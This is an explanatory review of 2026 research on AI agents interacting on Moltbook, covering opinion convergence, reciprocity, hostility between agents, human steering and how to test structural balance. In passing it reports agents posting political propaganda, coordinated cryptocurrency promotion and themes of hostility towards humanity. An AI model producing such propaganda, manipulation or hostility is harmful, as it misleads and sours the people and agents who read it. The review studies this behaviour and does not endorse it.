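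Each group in that study also ran on a single model. Mixing models from different developers could separate shared bias from conformity, because models with different biases would pull the group in different directions. The formula gives a rough idea of the outcome. Suppose half the agents run on a model biased towards one opinion, the other half run on a model equally biased towards the opposite opinion, and β is 2 for both. If each bias is below about 0.44, the even split is unstable and one side wins. Above that, the group can stay divided by model, with at least 85% of each model's agents on its preferred side. The group could divide this way even if no agent knew which model any other was running on.

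In Del Giudice and colleagues' unlabelled leader elections, agents running on models from several developers did not split by model family, but they had no obvious reason to prefer different candidates depending on their model. A harder test would be a policy question on which the models gave different answers when asked alone.

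## What happens on social platforms used by AI agents?

Studies of Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, have found neither general agreement nor hostile camps. Most of its agents post or comment only a few times and rarely hear back from the same agent, so few interact repeatedly, as agents in the models do. No study appears to have tested the platform for structural balance. People also write or steer an unknown share of its content.

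### Who runs the agents and what researchers can see

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them, vote them up or down, and set up topic communities. Officially, people can only watch, but they register the agents and give them instructions.

The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program for operating language-model agents. An owner writes a file describing the agent's personality, and Moltbook supplies another that explains how to use the site and suggests topics. The agent becomes active at intervals of four hours or more, reads what is new and decides whether to post or comment.

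The number of accounts on a platform is a poor measure of how many independent participants it has. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed in its first days, or about 88 agents each.

Researchers can download the text, author, time, community and vote totals of each Moltbook post, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) points out that they can't see who cast the votes. This is a serious limitation, because a downvote on another agent's post would be the closest thing on Moltbook to the "foe" markings that researchers used to study Slashdot.

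### Do the agents' posts become more alike?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for convergence in posts by 38,830 agents and comments by 18,285, written between the launch and 8 February. It represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists.

The average post soon barely changed from day to day, but individual posts differed from one another as much as before. A group's average can be stable even when its members disagree. If half the group says 0 every day and the other half says 1, the average is always 0.5.

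Three further tests found almost no sign that agents influenced one another:

- Agents' later posts were no closer to the platform's average than their earlier ones. The most active agents changed least.
- Agents did not move towards the kind of post that had earned them the most votes. Shuffling the votes at random gave nearly the same result.
- After commenting on a post, agents did not write more like it. The test compared about 20 posts before the comment with 20 after, so it mostly covers prolific agents. The average author wrote only seven or eight posts.

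In the averaging models, this would mean that agents give one another's opinions almost no weight. But the measure probably reflects a post's topic more than its position. Posts for and against the same proposal could count as similar, so the study doesn't establish whether agents came to agree on an issue.

No lasting leaders emerged either, as the accounts that drew the most attention changed from day to day. When Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, only one received valid recommendations, and those differed from one another. However, 30 of the 45 posts received no comments, so they provide little evidence of whom the agents would have named.

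*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February and found more signs of social influence. Among 9,214 agents with a stated persona, 71% wrote posts that matched it less closely after their most popular post than before. The paper concludes that votes pull agents away from their personas.

Another explanation is that the platform filled up with token posts, which were short, formulaic messages claiming units of a Moltbook cryptocurrency. They made up 57% of all posts in the data, and most appeared on a single day, 9 February. An agent that joined in would seem to abandon its persona whatever votes it had received. Li and colleagues may have found no such change because their data end on 8 February and leave out posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

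Feng and colleagues also report shared norms within communities. In 130 of the 189 communities with enough posts to analyze, a language model classified at least one cluster of similar posts as following a clear convention. The conventions may not have come from agents adapting to one another. About 86% of agents took part in only one community, so similar agents may have chosen the same one. One owner may also run many of the agents.

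Feng and colleagues also found 886 posts discussing the token posts in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of these were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached. Meanwhile, token posts made up 96% of everything published on 9 February, so a large joint effort can go ahead while others object to it.

### Do the agents form relationships?

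Agents rarely comment on the posts of agents that have commented on theirs. The studies measure this by reciprocity, which is roughly the share of links between agents that go both ways.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 15,083 | 1.0% |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 22,620 in the comment network | 1.1% |
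| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% |

Li compares this reciprocity with 20–30% in typical human social networks. Some of those networks may consist of friendships or follows rather than comments, so a comparison with human forums is fairer. Williams and Ferdinand also found far lower reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit and Bluesky, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026).

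The low figures are partly due to how briefly most agents take part. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median account was active for less than three minutes. Only 27% both posted and commented, and an account has to do both to have a mutual link. The data also include at most 100 comments per post, so some links are missing.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses data up to 4 February, also reports low reciprocity, a few highly connected accounts and clustered neighbourhoods. These clusters are not necessarily factions.

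The comments don't suggest closed camps. Price and colleagues used an algorithm to group accounts that commented on one another unusually often, and 70% of links ran between groups. They chose a setting that produces many small groups, which raises that figure. The links between groups could also be friendly or hostile. The closest thing to a bloc was a set of 14 accounts that promoted the same cryptocurrency in the same few communities. Their names all advertise the coin, so their owners probably set them up to promote it.

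### Does hostility spread?

Feng and colleagues had a language model label posts and comments as hostile if they openly attacked another agent. Hostile posts were about as common on Moltbook as on Reddit, but hostile comments were much rarer.

Hostility clustered within threads. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were too, compared with 3.6% otherwise. When an early comment was hostile, the share of later comments that were hostile rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. This may be because hostile comments provoked others or because the subject was contentious.

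Individual quarrels rarely escalated. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents tend to disengage from conflict. But Li cites an analysis in which more than 93% of all comments on Moltbook received no reply. To show that agents avoid hostility, a study would have to find that hostile comments receive fewer replies than others.

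The longest study suggests the opposite for posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covered 27 January to 6 May, with 177,496 agents that posted and 20,309 that commented. A program that had matched human judgement on 84% of 300 test items classified the tone of each text. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. The gap may be inflated if the program counted token posts as neutral, since few agents would have had reason to answer them.

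The table shows the tone of the replies.

| Tone of the text answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Neutral | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Positive | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| All comments | 20% | 54% | 27% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues describe the main pattern as neutralisation because replies to negative texts are most often neutral, but comments in general are neutral in almost the same proportion. Compared with comments in general, replies to negative texts are about 50% more likely to be negative and much less likely to be positive, so the table shows some contagion. The effect weakens when the most active tenth of agents are left out, with the negative share of replies to negative texts falling from 30% to 23%.

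The study compares Moltbook with earlier findings about people and, despite its title, has no human data of its own. It therefore can't show that negativity spreads less among agents than among people.

Tone is also a poor guide to agents' attitudes toward one another. If one agent complains about token posts and another replies that such posts are ruining the site, both texts are negative even though the agents agree.

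Agents seldom discuss politics, a possible source of factions. Jose and colleagues examined 673,127 posts by 93,714 agents, up to 5 March, and found that 2.5% were political and 1% were political propaganda. About half of the propaganda came from 50 agents, and 69% of the comments on it were neither political nor propaganda. The researchers didn't record whether comments agreed or disagreed with the posts, so their results can't show whether agents divided over politics.

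### Why losing touch is a third outcome

In most of the models described earlier, two agents that know each other are either friends or enemies. Real agents can also stop dealing with each other, which leaves them neither friends nor enemies. A population can therefore avoid splitting into camps without everyone becoming friends.

In the earlier triad, the planner's two friends, the coder and the tester, are hostile to each other. Repairing this triad under the local rule can unbalance others. If the coder and tester instead stop dealing with each other, no other triad becomes unbalanced, because every triad that contained their tie disappears. So if hostile pairs always lose touch, the group settles after at most as many changes as it has hostile ties.

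What remains depends on where the hostile ties were:

- If ten agents start in two hostile camps of five, 25 ties lapse. The 20 friendly ties that remain form two groups with no contact. Nobody is hostile any longer, but nothing brings the two groups' opinions together either.
- If coin tosses decide who starts as friends, the remaining friendly ties have about a 98% chance of connecting all ten agents, directly or through others. Under the averaging rule, they would then reach consensus on an issue, even though about half the pairs no longer speak.

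So losing touch can preserve a division or prevent one. Similarly, in the fading-attitudes model described earlier, small groups become indifferent instead of splitting.

Agents on Moltbook seem more likely to never form ties than to form them and let them lapse. In Li's data, the average account commented on posts by only three others. A better test of disengagement would be whether agents that stay active return less often to those that attacked them than to those that didn't.

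### How much do people steer?

Any pattern on Moltbook could come from the owners instead of the agents. Owners can tell an agent what to post, and a security flaw in the site's first days let people post directly as any agent.

Li tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

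Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as neither. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, a joke religion about crustaceans and hostility towards humanity, and found that none started with an agent classified as autonomous.

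The estimate is rough and probably understates how many agents act alone. An agent decides whether to post each time it wakes. If it posts with a fixed probability q, its coefficient of variation is about √(1 − q), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. The platform also went offline for nearly two days. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours would score about 1.45 over 20 gaps if one of them lasted 44 hours, and would count as "human-influenced" unless the calculation excluded that gap. When Li used windows of a few days, the autonomous share ranged from 9% before the shutdown to 48% just after it.

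Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. An owner can write one instruction to promote a coin and leave the agent to follow it on schedule for weeks.

Li checks the method mainly by looking at which agents came back first after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect them by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li writes elsewhere that scheduled agents returned before human-run ones. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, though the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when, by those dates, the site was still offline. If the site reopened that day, 44 hours would be right, and Li's six-hour window may start a day too late.

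A few operators can also distort the totals. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected, nearly all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li suspects that a single operator ran all four, though the content of their comments varied more than usual. Agreement among accounts with the same operator would not show that agents had converged.

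### What a test of balance would need

None of these studies codes each tie between agents as friendly or hostile, and no published study of Moltbook appears to have done so and tested whether the resulting network is balanced. Feng and colleagues come closest, but they labelled individual comments, not how one agent treats another over time. Their labels also can't identify friends, because a comment that isn't hostile may be neutral.

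Researchers could build such a record from the public comments by coding each one for its stance towards the agent it answers, then combining all of one agent's comments to another. With reciprocity of 1–3%, nearly all ties would run one way, so the result would depend heavily on how the researchers scored one-way ties. They would also need to group accounts by owner, because 88 agents with the same owner and instructions could otherwise look like a faction.
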